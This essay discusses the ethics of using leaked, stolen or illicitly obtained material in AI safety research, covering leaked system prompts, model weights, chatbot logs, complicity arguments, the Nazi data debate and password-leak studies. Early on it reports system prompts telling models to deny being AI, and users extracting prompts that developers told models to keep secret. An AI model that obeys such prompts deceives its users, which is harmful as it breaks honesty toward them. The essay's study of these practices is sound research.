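# The Ethics of Using Leaked, Stolen or Illicitly Obtained Material in AI Safety Research

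## What is illicit-origin material, and why do safety researchers want it?

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Developers rarely disclose these prompts, so the team took them from six collections of leaked or publicly disclosed prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against their users, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

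AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems fail or do harm and how to prevent it, often face the choice that this team faced. They can download the evidence they want, but the people with the right to release it never agreed to do so. Illicit-origin material is data, code or models that became available through a hack, an unauthorised leak, an accidental disclosure or another breach of law or duty. It can include system prompts, stolen model files, private chatbot conversations and records of crime.

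### Definition and borderline cases

The idea comes from computer security, where researchers were already working with stolen databases before the present generation of chatbots. Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, defined such datasets by the way in which someone collected them. Their definition covers three routes:

- someone exploits a vulnerability in a computer system, as when an attacker uses a flaw in a server to copy its customer records;
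- the owner discloses data without meaning to, as when a company leaves source code on a public server;
- a person with access leaks the data without authority, as when an employee posts a confidential model file.

Whether material has an illicit origin depends on how it was obtained, whatever its content. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes versions of its system prompts, and anyone may study those. A copy that a user extracted and posted without the company's agreement has an illicit origin, even where it matches the published text word for word.

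Some material is illicit because of how it was made. Photographing the sexual abuse of a child is a crime, even if later copies of the image are passed on lawfully. None of the three routes quite describes this, so the broader definition adds "another breach of law or duty".

Extracting a system prompt from a chatbot is a borderline case. Users can often do it by wording a request the right way. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 prompts from 62 vendors and could label only 31 of them as official publications; most of the rest were extracted by users or reconstructed. On one view, these users didn't break into anything, because they only asked a question of a product they were entitled to use. On another, they got around the developer's attempt to withhold the text, which looks much like exploiting a vulnerability. The second view seems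 right wherever the developer had plainly told the model to keep its instructions private, though the wrong is mild compared with breaking into the company's servers.

Scraping, the automated copying of web pages, may break a contract even when the pages are open to any visitor, because many sites forbid it in their terms of service. Thomas and colleagues list breach of contract among the legal risks to researchers, and they add that computer-misuse laws can cover unauthorised use of a system even where no technical barrier prevented it. If the site gives permission, there is no breach of contract, but the words on the page may still belong to someone who never expected a researcher to collect them.

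### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the demand for this material exists because outsiders can see so little of a commercial AI system. A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and examine what happens inside it.

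An open-weight model is one whose developer has deliberately published its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the pieces the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next piece of text. With a closed model, a researcher enters text into an interface and gets text back from a hidden procedure, which may include several models, or filters before and after the model. If the answer is alarming, an outsider cannot be sure whether the trained model, the system prompt or a filter caused it.

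For many purposes, researchers can lawfully use open-weight models instead of leaked weights. They can use them to study how safety training works in general, or how easily a user can remove it. The case for using leaked weights therefore has to rest on a question about a particular closed model.

Companies could fill the gap by disclosing more, but on the whole they have disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, against 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of that fall comes from changes in the scoring, since the researchers raised the bar for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, according to their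 web summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the summary also reports a drop in cooperation, which the changed indicators don't explain as easily. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

What companies choose to disclose matters as much as how much they disclose. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but often describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that can make a model look better than it is. Patsakis and colleagues found a similar pattern in system prompts when they compared five official Claude prompts with leaked counterparts. The leaked prompts were on average more than six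 times as long, and a much smaller share of their words concerned safety.

Developers can have legitimate reasons for this kind of secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that they have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Lin and colleagues want system prompts to face independent review, but accept that keeping a prompt private protects a product from attack and guards its design. A researcher who opens a leaked file may therefore correct a one-sided public record and expose a legitimate secret at the same time.

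Real use is even harder to observe. Wan and colleagues list usage after release, and its effects on society, among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Providers hold the conversations, so outsiders mostly see what providers choose to summarise. Asking users for permission helps only partly, since people who know that a researcher will read their messages may write different ones. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work on criminals in underground markets, which concluded that researchers had to observe the traders covertly because asking for consent could change what they did.

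Leaked material is a poor sample, even though it can seem to solve these problems. Lin and colleagues warn that their collection may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract. Nobody can fully confirm that a leaked prompt matches the one in use, and leaked conversations come only from users of the compromised service.

Thomas and colleagues also give two ordinary reasons for using illicit data. Reusing data costs less than collecting it afresh, and a shared dataset lets other scientists check a result. Saving money is the weaker justification, because the researcher gets the benefit while the people in the data bear any risk of further exposure.

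The table sets out the four kinds of material that safety researchers are most likely to meet.

| Material | Who suffers the wrong | What a study could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and source code | The developer, and possibly the public if others misuse the model | How a closed model works inside, and how well its safeguards hold against someone who can alter it |
| System prompts | The developer | What a product's instructions require, and whether they serve its users |
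| Private chatbot conversations | The people who wrote them, anyone they mention, and the service that held them | What people really ask, and how models respond to distress or to requests for harmful help |
| Data produced by or for crime | Above all the victims of the crime | How offenders use AI, and whether training data or model outputs contain criminal material |

Theft of private conversations with AI models is a current problem. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that attackers had stolen users' prompts from three firms that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to such firms, dropped the three and removed 125 of its connections from the list that qualified for "zero data retention", a setting for customers who want no record kept.

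### Distinctions that change the ethics

Obtaining material is different from secondary use, which means studying what someone else obtained. Thomas and colleagues write that hacking into a computer to extract information is usually unethical as well as illegal. Few people in the debate defend it as a research method, and the disagreement is about secondary use. Lin and colleagues state that they did not extract, reverse-engineer or solicit any prompts. The Cambridge group behind the 2017 definition has also studied material that others obtained. In a short post on Light Blue Touchpaper, it describes its earlier work on leaked databases from "booters", services that sell attacks to knock websites offline.

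The distinction between obtaining material illicitly and using it afterwards becomes less clear when a researcher pays for a stolen file or signals that a leak would be welcome, since either could encourage another theft. Secondary use can also be illegal. Passing a dataset to a colleague may infringe copyright. Possessing indecent images of children is an offence in Britain, the United States and Germany regardless of who made or first collected them, and there is generally no exemption for research.

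It also matters whether the breach wronged a company or private individuals. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a US statement of ethical principles for computing research, allows that organisations "may warrant different consideration from that of individuals". A company arguably owes its customers some account of what its system prompt contains, and if the prompt leaks, the company can rewrite it, defend it in public or call its lawyers. If someone's conversation with a chatbot about an illness or a marriage leaks, they can do none of these things and may never learn that it happened.

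It is important to consider the affected people, meaning those whose information, images or words are in the material, whether or not they owned it. Someone who steals data from a hosting firm wrongs the firm, but the data contains its customers' words. Theft from a company can also harm outsiders, since a stolen model could help a criminal attack people who had no dealings with its developer.

Finally, material differs in whether it still circulates freely or has been taken down at its victims' request. When thousands of people already have a file, one more reader probably adds little to the harm the original theft or leak has already done. Model weights are the extreme case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and the same must be true of leaked weights once enough people have copied them.

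The reasoning reverses when material has been withdrawn. If the hosts have deleted a set of conversations, a researcher's copy may be one of the last, and a paper that describes it may lead readers to look for other copies. A request for deletion is also the closest most affected people can come to refusing. Under *The Menlo Report*, consent includes the freedom to withdraw without penalty, and when a study has gone ahead without consent, ethics boards often require the researcher to tell people afterwards and let them have their data destroyed.

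### Ethics boards and the Menlo principles

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research before it starts. American universities call it an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics board or committee (REB or REC). Many boards began in response to scandals in medical research. Their founding text in the United States is the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles for protecting human subjects.

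Computing research fitted that scheme badly. US rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A computer scientist who downloads a leaked database meets nobody, and may conclude that the rules do not apply. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues thought this a misreading. They counted as private information even data that fraudsters had captured from people's online transactions, and they proposed that reviewers look at whether a study could harm humans, directly or otherwise. They kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth:

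- **Respect for persons:** people decide for themselves whether to take part, normally through informed consent, and those who cannot decide receive protection.
- **Beneficence:** researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, keeping the probable harms as small and the probable benefits as large as they can.
- **Justice:** everyone deserves equal consideration, and researchers share out the burdens and benefits of a study fairly.
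- **Respect for law and public interest:** researchers check which laws and contracts apply, are open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

Illicit-origin material makes all four principles hard to satisfy. Researchers usually cannot get consent, and none of the studies that Thomas and colleagues examined had obtained it. Under beneficence, researchers should estimate the harm to people whom they often cannot identify, let alone contact. Justice is perhaps the most difficult, because *The Menlo Report* warns against choosing a population for convenience, and people are in a stolen dataset only because a thief could get their data.

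Under its fourth principle, *The Menlo Report* allows for a researcher departing from laws that conflict with one another or with the public interest, provided the researcher has an ethically defensible reason and accepts the consequences. The principle also requires openness. As a rule of thumb for this, the social-research textbook *Bit by Bit*, in *6.4.4 Respect for Law and Public Interest*, suggests considering whether the researcher would be comfortable if a home-town newspaper described the procedures on its front page. This is a demanding test for work on stolen data, since the newspaper's readers might include people whose data the researcher had used.

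Thomas and colleagues found the Menlo guidance useful but incomplete for data of illicit origin. Its principles deal mainly with how a study affects people, and a researcher could satisfy them in that respect even if the study would have been impossible without someone else's crime.

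## Does using stolen material make a researcher complicit in the theft?

A researcher whose study could not exist without a theft seems complicit in it. That impression combines four separate charges: that the researcher helped cause this theft or the next one, that they are profiting from a wrong, that using the material signals approval of how the thief got it, and that reading it wrongs the affected people a second time. A defence against one charge often fails against another.

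Researchers who had no part in a theft can usually rebut the charge that they caused it, though this is harder when people leak material in the hope that someone will study it. Profiting from a wrong may create obligations to the victims, but it is seldom a reason to abandon a study. Researchers can remove much of the appearance of approval by saying honestly where the material came from. The hardest charge to answer is that using the material commits a new wrong against people, because this concerns the researchers' own conduct and would apply even if the thief had acted alone and long ago.

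### Contributing to the theft

Complicity means sharing moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) bases this responsibility on causation. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to another person's wrongdoing. People who carry out a wrong together are more than accomplices, since each bears full responsibility. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect is less than an accomplice, and this may be true of someone who pardons a wrong that is entirely in the past. An accomplice must also know that they are contributing, but they need not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

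On this account, using stolen material afterwards looks innocent, because a download today cannot have caused a theft last year. But staying silent while a wrong is happening may contribute to it. *Making sense of it all*, a paper on the first genome-edited babies, applies Lepora and Goodin's conditions to the colleagues the scientist He Jiankui had confided in, and suggests that their silence may have made them partly responsible for the experiment. The equivalent in computing would be a researcher who finds a chatbot company's database exposed online, tells nobody, and keeps collecting new conversations as they arrive.

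*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes the philosopher Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what others do if they intentionally participate in it, even if their participation makes no causal difference. This requires a "participatory intention", which is an intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. Kutz gives the example of Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on military technology that the US Defense Department funds. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the funder's project, so she shares in that project.

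Someone who finds a leaked file afterwards has no joint project with the thief. But suppose a researcher belongs to a forum that trades methods of extracting confidential files, asks its members for one company's model, and thanks whoever delivers it. Under Kutz's principle, that researcher would be complicit even if the leak would have happened anyway. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can keep believing they are detached whatever they do. She asks instead whether a person's description of their role is coherent, given the aims and rules of the practice they have joined. By that standard, a laboratory whose research plan relies on a steady supply of new leaks would find it hard to maintain that it only studies what turns up.

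The more serious causal argument concerns future wrongs. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, point out that condoning a wrong today can help to sustain a practice and so contribute to later wrongs. According to this incentive argument, if researchers reward leaks with attention, there will be more leaks. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, describe a version that judges general rules by their results. If a rule permits the use of atrocity data, young scientists could learn from it that they may bargain with evil when the findings are good enough.

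Transplant medicine offers some evidence on whether refusal works. *Transplant ethics under scrutiny* urges the medical profession to reject papers that rely on organs from executed prisoners, and describes a call to boycott Chinese transplant research over the practice. *Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*, an article sympathetic to the campaign, says the academic embargo, along with other sanctions and dialogue, substantially helped move China towards reform. Several governments were applying pressure at the same time, so the embargo's own effect is hard to determine. *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China* found that Chinese journals had tightened their general ethics requirements but still declined to adopt a rule against data from unethical transplants. Nine of the eleven journals in that study were in MEDLINE, the main index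 of medical literature, so researchers whose papers foreign journals refused could still publish somewhere visible.

A boycott of this kind could work because the penalty falls on people close to the practice. Journals can also take away the reward of publication by retracting papers. Veltman (2025) recounts in *Ethics in editorship* how one genetics journal published 18 genetic-profiling studies of vulnerable populations in China, which led to the largest set of retractions ever made over human rights. The researchers in those cases had gathered the data themselves or worked with those who did.

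Most data thieves want a ransom, a sale or a reputation among other hackers, and are unlikely to be motivated by an academic citation. People who leak for an audience are an exception. Users who extract system prompts and post them in public collections, like the ones Lin and colleagues used, get little from it except attention, and a paper that relies on a collection gives them some. The argument that using stolen material encourages theft is therefore strongest for some of the mildest wrongs and weakest for the theft of private conversations for money. One paper probably makes little difference even to someone who collects prompts, though a whole field that prized leaked material might.

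### Benefiting from the theft

A researcher who played no part in a leak can still gain a publication, a grant or a job from it. *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (Goodin and Barry, 2014) focuses on people in this position, excluding anyone who committed the wrong, conspired in it or knowingly let it happen. The duty to repair a harm normally falls on whoever is at fault. Butt's *On Benefiting from Injustice* opens with the example of a person who sets fire to a neighbour's hedge and therefore owes the neighbour compensation. It is less clear whether someone who merely profits from the fire owes anything.

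Some philosophers think that people who innocently benefit from wrongdoing can owe the victims something, at least when nobody can make the wrongdoer compensate them. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, accept this only where taking and keeping the benefit sustains the harm. By that condition, a researcher who keeps a stranger's stolen conversation plausibly sustains the harm, because the person remains exposed for as long as the copy exists. Keeping a table of averages drawn from the same conversations probably doesn't sustain the harm.

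Other philosophers doubt that innocently benefiting from a wrong creates any duty. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* summarises Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's objection that the leading explanations of such a duty also imply that victims would be obliged to accept the benefits if offered them. Hardly anyone believes victims have that obligation.

Researchers cannot rely too much on this defence, since much of the debate concerns people who could not avoid benefiting. Goodin and Pasternak argue in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing* that even those people may act wrongly if they intend, in certain ways, to benefit. A researcher who downloads a leak could have avoided benefiting, and does intend to benefit. Their exact intention still matters. If they would gladly have obtained the same records by agreement, they want the knowledge and the theft is incidental,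 but if they hope for a breach because their next paper depends on one, they have begun to welcome the wrongdoing.

Researchers cannot easily give up what they gain from stolen material, because a finding cannot be handed back. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* distinguishes giving a tainted benefit to the victims from returning it to society's general pool. Publishing a result for anyone to use does only the second. The people in a leaked chat log would gain more if the researchers warned the chat service about data that was still exposed, or pressed it to fix the flaw that allowed the theft.

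*The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* takes the most permissive view, arguing that benefiting from unethical past research is acceptable, and even required, when the current research is valuable enough. This argument is persuasive when using the results does no further harm to the original victims, but leaked data often involves people whom a study could still hurt.

### The debate over Nazi medical data

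Much of this reasoning comes from a long argument over experiments on prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp. During the Second World War, the German air force wanted to know how long airmen could survive in the North Sea and how best to revive them. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, reports that the experimenters used 300 to 400 prisoners, mostly Poles and Russians, and killed about 80. They kept prisoners in tanks of icy water for hours or left them naked in freezing weather, then tried to rewarm some. American troops later found the records, and scientists cited the results for decades.

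The argument for using such material is that it is sometimes needed. The physiologist Robert Pozos studied cold exposure in volunteers, but Caplan recalls that these studies came nowhere near lethal temperatures, which only the Dachau experiments had reached. Caplan argued about thirty years ago that using such information is justifiable if there is no other way to save a life or to prevent disability or intense suffering. He does not accept national security as a reason. Farahani and Janhonen add the utilitarian argument that nobody can undo the original harm, so discarding a life-saving result would only cause a second loss. They reject the more sentimental argument that using the data gives meaning to the victims' deaths, because it again measures the victims by their usefulness as research subjects.

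Opponents reply that the prisoners never consented, and that using the data now treats them as a resource that can still be exploited. Many also give special weight to the views of survivors and their families, who disagree among themselves. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, Pozos describes relatives who fear that continued use expresses support for Nazi ideas, and a small number of Dachau survivors who think it permissible. His own opinion changed. According to Farahani and Janhonen, he had concluded by 1992 that scientists should have access to the data but should not cite it, and he chose to leave it out of his own work.

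Critics have also questioned the quality of the data. In *Nazi Science*, Berger (1990) reviewed the hypothermia experiments and found "critical shortcomings in scientific content and credibility". According to Pozos, Berger thought the experiments were poorly designed and the data shoddy, and saw no reason to trust Sigmund Rascher, a leading experimenter and a murderer. Leo Alexander, the US Army doctor whose report publicised the results, at first urged American rescue services to adopt rapid rewarming in hot water, but according to the science programme NOVA, he later judged the results undependable.

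Pozos defends the data, pointing out that Rascher had better-trained colleagues and that the non-fatal cooling curves resembled American records of pilots rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers also found, as the Dachau experiments had, that another person's body heat is a poor way to rewarm someone and that alcohol does not change how fast a person cools.

These agreements support Pozos's case less than they seem to, because doctors no longer need the Dachau results where ethical studies can check them. In the lethal range, where nobody can check them, a doctor has to trust measurements that a criminal team took on starving prisoners. Berger's criticism therefore weakens the argument from last resort, since unreliable data is a poor way to save anyone.

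*Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about his article, protested that the journal had opposed publishing the Nazi results and then printed them at length to discredit them. The difficulty is that someone has to examine tainted material to find out whether it is worth anything, and the same is true of a leaked file that may be fake.

### Signalling approval

Farahani and Janhonen take two further forms of complicity from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. In complicity by flattery, using the data endorses how someone obtained it, even if the user doesn't intend it to. In complicity by not denouncing, the user fails to condemn the method. Both depend on what an act conveys to other people, so a researcher can address them by being explicit.

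Caplan worries most that tainted findings will become ordinary knowledge, as when a useful number is copied from a report into a textbook and readers eventually don't know that people died to produce it. He wants teachers to tell the history and authors to choose their words carefully, down to whether "data" or "experiment" is the right term. Farahani and Janhonen want authors to label such research as unethical whenever they cite it and to omit the perpetrators' names.

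When a paper describes leaked prompts only as "publicly available", a later researcher who reuses the dataset may never learn that the developers had withheld them. A provenance statement prevents this by explaining, in about a paragraph, where the material came from, how it was released and why its use was judged acceptable. The statement answers the charge that the researcher approves of the theft fairly well, but it does nothing for a person whose messages the researcher has read.

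Complicity also depends on how remote a person is from the wrongdoing. Catholic ethics grades cooperation with evil this way, and Farahani and Janhonen note that the Vatican accepted COVID-19 vaccines on this ground despite their link to cell lines from aborted foetuses. They argue that choosing a tainted dataset for a study is a more active form of cooperation than receiving a treatment that results from it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who studies stolen conversations has more to justify than an engineer who later reads the paper and fixes a product.

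### Where the comparison with leaked data fails

*Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?* (Douglas, 2018) argues that internet researchers face the same problems as scientists in other fields who use ill-gotten information. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) also draws on the Nazi debate, and concludes that research on hacked data is ethically problematic but may be acceptable in exceptional cases that meet six requirements. The cases are alike in that someone other than the researcher did the wrong, the people in the data never agreed to the research, and the findings might help others.

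Leaking a system prompt is far less serious than the killings at Dachau. The Dachau measurements also exist only because of criminal experiments, whereas chatbot logs exist because customers wanted answers, and a thief only takes them. Studying stolen logs therefore does not endorse a cruel method of research. Images of child abuse are closer to the Dachau records in this respect, because making them was itself the abuse.

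In other ways, leaked data is the harder case. Someone whose conversation about a drinking problem has leaked may still lose a job if a study leads their employer to it. The prisoners who died at Dachau can't be harmed further, although their families and their memory can. Data thieves are also still active and can respond to incentives, unlike the Nazi regime. The scientific doubts differ as well, since those about leaked logs concern authenticity and sampling rather than measurement methods.

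### "It is already public"

The most common defence of using stolen material in research is that it is already public. Defenders argue that the harm has already happened and that criminals will read the material whatever researchers do. If researchers alone refuse to use it, society is harmed by the leak and learns nothing from it.

The argument that using already public material adds no harm is strong as a claim about consequences, especially when the material is widely copied and contains nothing personal. But it assumes that exposure is all or nothing. A file on an obscure forum is public in a sense, but a paper can bring it new readers, and a cleaned, searchable version makes it easier to find a particular person in it. Estimating this added harm is a separate task. The argument also no longer applies once the hosts have withdrawn the material.

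The other reply is that publication by a thief does not give others permission to use the material. A diary that a burglar has scattered in the street still belongs to its writer, even though every passer-by can read it. Researchers already apply a similar idea to posts that users made public themselves. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) note in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that people who study online communities may avoid quoting such posts in full because a quotation can cause harm. If people keep some claim over words they chose to publish, they surely keep one over words that a thief published without their consent.

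A researcher who uses stolen material may also be charged with wronging the affected people again, and this charge does not depend on any theory of complicity. Farahani and Janhonen describe a view of dignity that explains why the charge matters. The philosopher Carol Quinn ties dignity to control over one's life, and holds that victims of the Nazi experiments, or their families, must control the data if the victims' dignity is to recover. A leak also takes control away from people, and a researcher who decides alone what to do with their messages keeps it from them. The charge applies fully to private conversations but only slightly to a system prompt, which describes a product.

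### Scenario B: the stolen job applications

Kohno and colleagues, two computer security researchers and a philosopher, devised a test case, Scenario B, in which the good a study might do conflicts directly with the victims' wishes. A company uses an AI system to match job applicants with employers, and the public suspects, without proof, that the system is biased by race and gender. Thieves steal the applications, the record of past matches and the matching model, and post them all online. A research group takes a copy. Many applicants then ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and every publicly available copy disappears, but the researchers still have theirs. They can study it and report what they find without identifying anyone, or they can do nothing.

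Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its results. An action is right when no alternative would have better ones. Kohno and colleagues use utilitarianism, which measures results by people's well-being, and apply it to the single decision instead of to a general rule. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Finding a job for which one is qualified is a measurable part of well-being.
2. The study would show whether the system is biased or open to manipulation, and would propose remedies, so more people would find such jobs.
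3. The applicants in the data have already suffered the harm of the theft and release.
4. Analysts expect the company to process a hundred times as many applicants a month within five years, so the people who stand to gain far outnumber those in the stolen files.
5. Some applicants would be unhappy about the study, or would have their wishes overridden, but the greater number on the other side outweighs this too.

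The researchers should therefore study the data. This conclusion relies heavily on the growth forecast. The study is better than doing nothing if the total benefit to future applicants is greater than the total further harm to the people in the stolen data. If there are a hundred times as many future applicants as people in the data, the study does more harm than good only if the average further harm to each person in the data is more than a hundred times the average benefit to each applicant.

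Deontological ethics starts from duties and rights. In the version that Immanuel Kant developed, every person has dignity, and nobody may use another person merely as a means to an end. Kohno and colleagues reason from this to the opposite conclusion:

1. Applicants have a right to privacy, which covers information they meant to keep private even after a thief has published it.
2. If anyone doubts that, many applicants have also said expressly that they want the data deleted.
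3. The study would require the researchers to keep a copy, and to go on keeping it after publication in case the company disputed the results. Both would defy the request.
4. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but violating one group's privacy in order to protect another group treats the first merely as a means.
5. Asking the victims for consent would not solve the problem, because the researchers would have to use the stolen data to find them.

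The researchers should therefore not use the data. Neither argument depends on complicity with the thieves or on the company's loss of its trade secrets. The Kantian argument would be much the same if the data had leaked by accident, because it concerns what the researchers owe the applicants.

Kohno and colleagues designed the scenario so that the two approaches would give different answers, and discarded scenarios in which the answers matched. It therefore shows that the approaches can conflict, but not how often they do. The conflict depends on several stipulations, most importantly that the benefits are large and almost certain and that the researchers have only two options.

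In the scenario, the study is certain to settle whether the system is biased, and anyone who loses a place on a shortlist because of the remedy will find another job that they want. Real studies guarantee neither. If the research has a one in a hundred chance of leading to a working remedy, the hundredfold advantage in the arithmetic above disappears, and the arithmetic no longer justifies the study once the average victim's harm exceeds the average applicant's gain. A consequentialist who judged rules instead of single acts might reject the study even sooner, if a general practice of overriding deletion requests made people less willing to trust companies or scientists with their data.

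Kohno and colleagues also simplify the Kantian side by treating duties as absolute. They say that they left aside duties that a more pressing one can override. Someone who accepts such duties could agree that privacy matters greatly and still allow a study that was the only way to prevent a grave injustice.

Of the changes to the scenario, allowing more than two options matters most. Kohno and colleagues mention that real researchers could go to an ethics board, consult representatives of the applicants and of people whom the bias might harm, or even let those groups lead the decision. The privacy claims concern the applications, while much of the question about bias concerns the model, so the researchers could also delete the applications and keep the model. They could then test it on invented applications, or on those of volunteers, changing only the details that suggest race or gender.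 They could no longer count past victims of bias, and would still be using the company's property without its consent. They would also have to make sure that the model could not reproduce the applications it was trained on. But they would have honoured most of what the applicants asked for and could still learn whether the system discriminates.

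## How have security researchers handled leaked data?

Kohno and colleagues invented Scenario B, but security researchers have been making similar decisions about real stolen data since at least 2009. In the most common case, criminals break into a website, copy its users' passwords and post them online, and researchers then download them.

### Passwords and the 2012 panel

The best-known list of leaked passwords came from the website RockYou in December 2009 and holds about 32 million passwords. Researchers want such lists because the lawful substitutes are poor. Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues (2012) explain in *It's Not Stealing If You Need It* that passwords people make up for a study are unrealistic, and that researchers usually can't obtain real ones for security reasons. Researchers have used the leaked lists to test whether common rules for choosing passwords make them harder to guess,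 and to measure how often people reuse one password on several sites.

Thomas and colleagues describe limits that several of these teams set themselves. One team treated its lists as confidential even though anyone could download them, and shared them only with researchers who agreed to ethical standards. The team studying reuse worked with scrambled versions of the email addresses. Such limits matter, as two websites illustrate. LeakedSource sold access to leaked passwords, and police arrested its operators, whereas Have I Been Pwned tells people whether their own details have leaked and never displays a password.

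Password researchers usually rely on the "already public" defence, and add that their studies identify nobody and that attackers build tools from the same lists. This defence works fairly well for people whose passwords are on the lists, but it overlooks everyone else. In *PassGPT+* (2026), a study of password-guessing models, the researchers say they add no new attack capability against any specific group of users, because they use only leaks that others have already released and studied. Yet they found that a model trained on a single old leak still guesses modern passwords well, so any added harm from a better guessing tool would fall mostly on people whose passwords never leaked. The researchers acknowledge some offensive risk but argue that defenders gain more.

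The 2012 paper by Egelman and colleagues records a panel on whether research using illicit data is ethical. According to Thomas and colleagues, the panellists agreed that such research needs a clear benefit to society, and that using a public dataset does not exempt a study from ethics review. The panellists' written positions differ more than this summary suggests.

Joseph Bonneau, who had used leaked passwords himself, wanted to borrow the norms of "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws to get them fixed. Researchers would do no harm, for instance by removing usernames, and would tell the company about the leak. Sonia Chiasson was stricter and would accept a study only if it could not conceivably harm the victims. She rejected harming a few people for the greater good. She also suggested that researchers try to get consent afterwards, since they often have the victims' email addresses.

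David Dittrich, a co-author of the Menlo Report, argued that private data remains private when a thief posts it on a public website. He warned that if researchers could skip review by calling such data public, people might start stealing data to supply them.

Stuart Schechter described how a study can harm people without naming them. In his example, researchers use stolen medical records to build a program that predicts a degenerative mental illness. Anyone with a copy of the records could then run the program to learn which patients probably have the illness, including undiagnosed patients. Schechter proposed that researchers go ahead only if the social benefits outweigh the harms and they can reasonably expect that the great majority of people in the data would consent.

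Schechter's test gives sensible results for passwords, since most users would probably not object to statistics that help protect them, but it works badly for data about criminals, who would be very unlikely to agree to a study meant to stop them.

### What researchers wrote about their choices

Five years after the panel, Thomas and colleagues examined how researchers had justified using illicit data. They started from papers they already knew, searched for others, and followed citations to and from these papers. Their counts cover 28 works on malware, passwords, leaked databases, classified documents and financial records, a few of which were not peer-reviewed. They call the selection subjective, and they favoured papers that raised interesting ethical issues, so ordinary practice was probably worse than their figures suggest.

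They found five common justifications, and thought some much better than others.

| Justification | Assessment by Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Others have already published work on this data | Weak: the earlier work may have been unethical, and a new use needs its own defence |
| The data is public | Insufficient: new techniques can expose people in public data |
| The study adds no harm | Sound only if the researchers identify nobody and, where necessary, store the data securely; with child abuse images, every viewing is a further harm |
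| Criminals already use the data, so defenders must too | May be sound if the study prevents more harm than it creates |
| The study is impossible without this data | May be sound if the public benefits enough and the study adds no harm |

They also recorded three kinds of safeguard: secure storage, refusing to identify people, and controlled sharing, in which other researchers get only part of the data or must sign an agreement. The harms they looked for included:

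- breaking the law to obtain the data;
- giving criminals useful results;
- identifying people or exposing sensitive details about them;
- distressing or endangering the researchers;
- changing people's behaviour, for example by encouraging more leaks.

They also listed four benefits. A shared dataset lets researchers compare methods, some data exists nowhere else, data on attacks helps researchers build defences, and leaks can show how people and institutions really behave.

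Few of the papers discussed these matters fully. Only 12 of the 28 had an ethics section, and only four discussed controlled sharing. Twenty-four did not mention an ethics board. Two had a board's approval, but only because the research also included surveys or other work with human subjects. Another two had exemptions. One exemption rested partly on the claim that the data contained no personally identifiable information, although it probably included email addresses and internet addresses.

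Researchers working on the same data often gave different reasons for using it, or none. Some did not discuss harms. Thomas and colleagues found no safeguards in the studies of leaked criminal forums, and some researchers had republished whole datasets, including private information. Others left out good arguments for their work. Several teams studied leaked malware code without discussing ethics, although such research helps defenders detect attacks. Another researcher used the Panama Papers, the leaked files of a law firm that set up offshore companies, to test whether new tax laws had worked, but did not explicitly make the strong public-interest argument for doing so.

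Some harms appear only after the work has begun. In 2012, someone hijacked 420,000 poorly protected devices, used them to scan the whole internet, and published the results. Two researchers who compared these results with their own network records realised that they had the addresses of devices that anyone could break into. They kept the list secret while they looked for an acceptable way to act on it. Their secrecy did not stop others from finding vulnerable devices, and four years later criminals exploited the same weakness to build Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices.

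### Studying criminals and extremists

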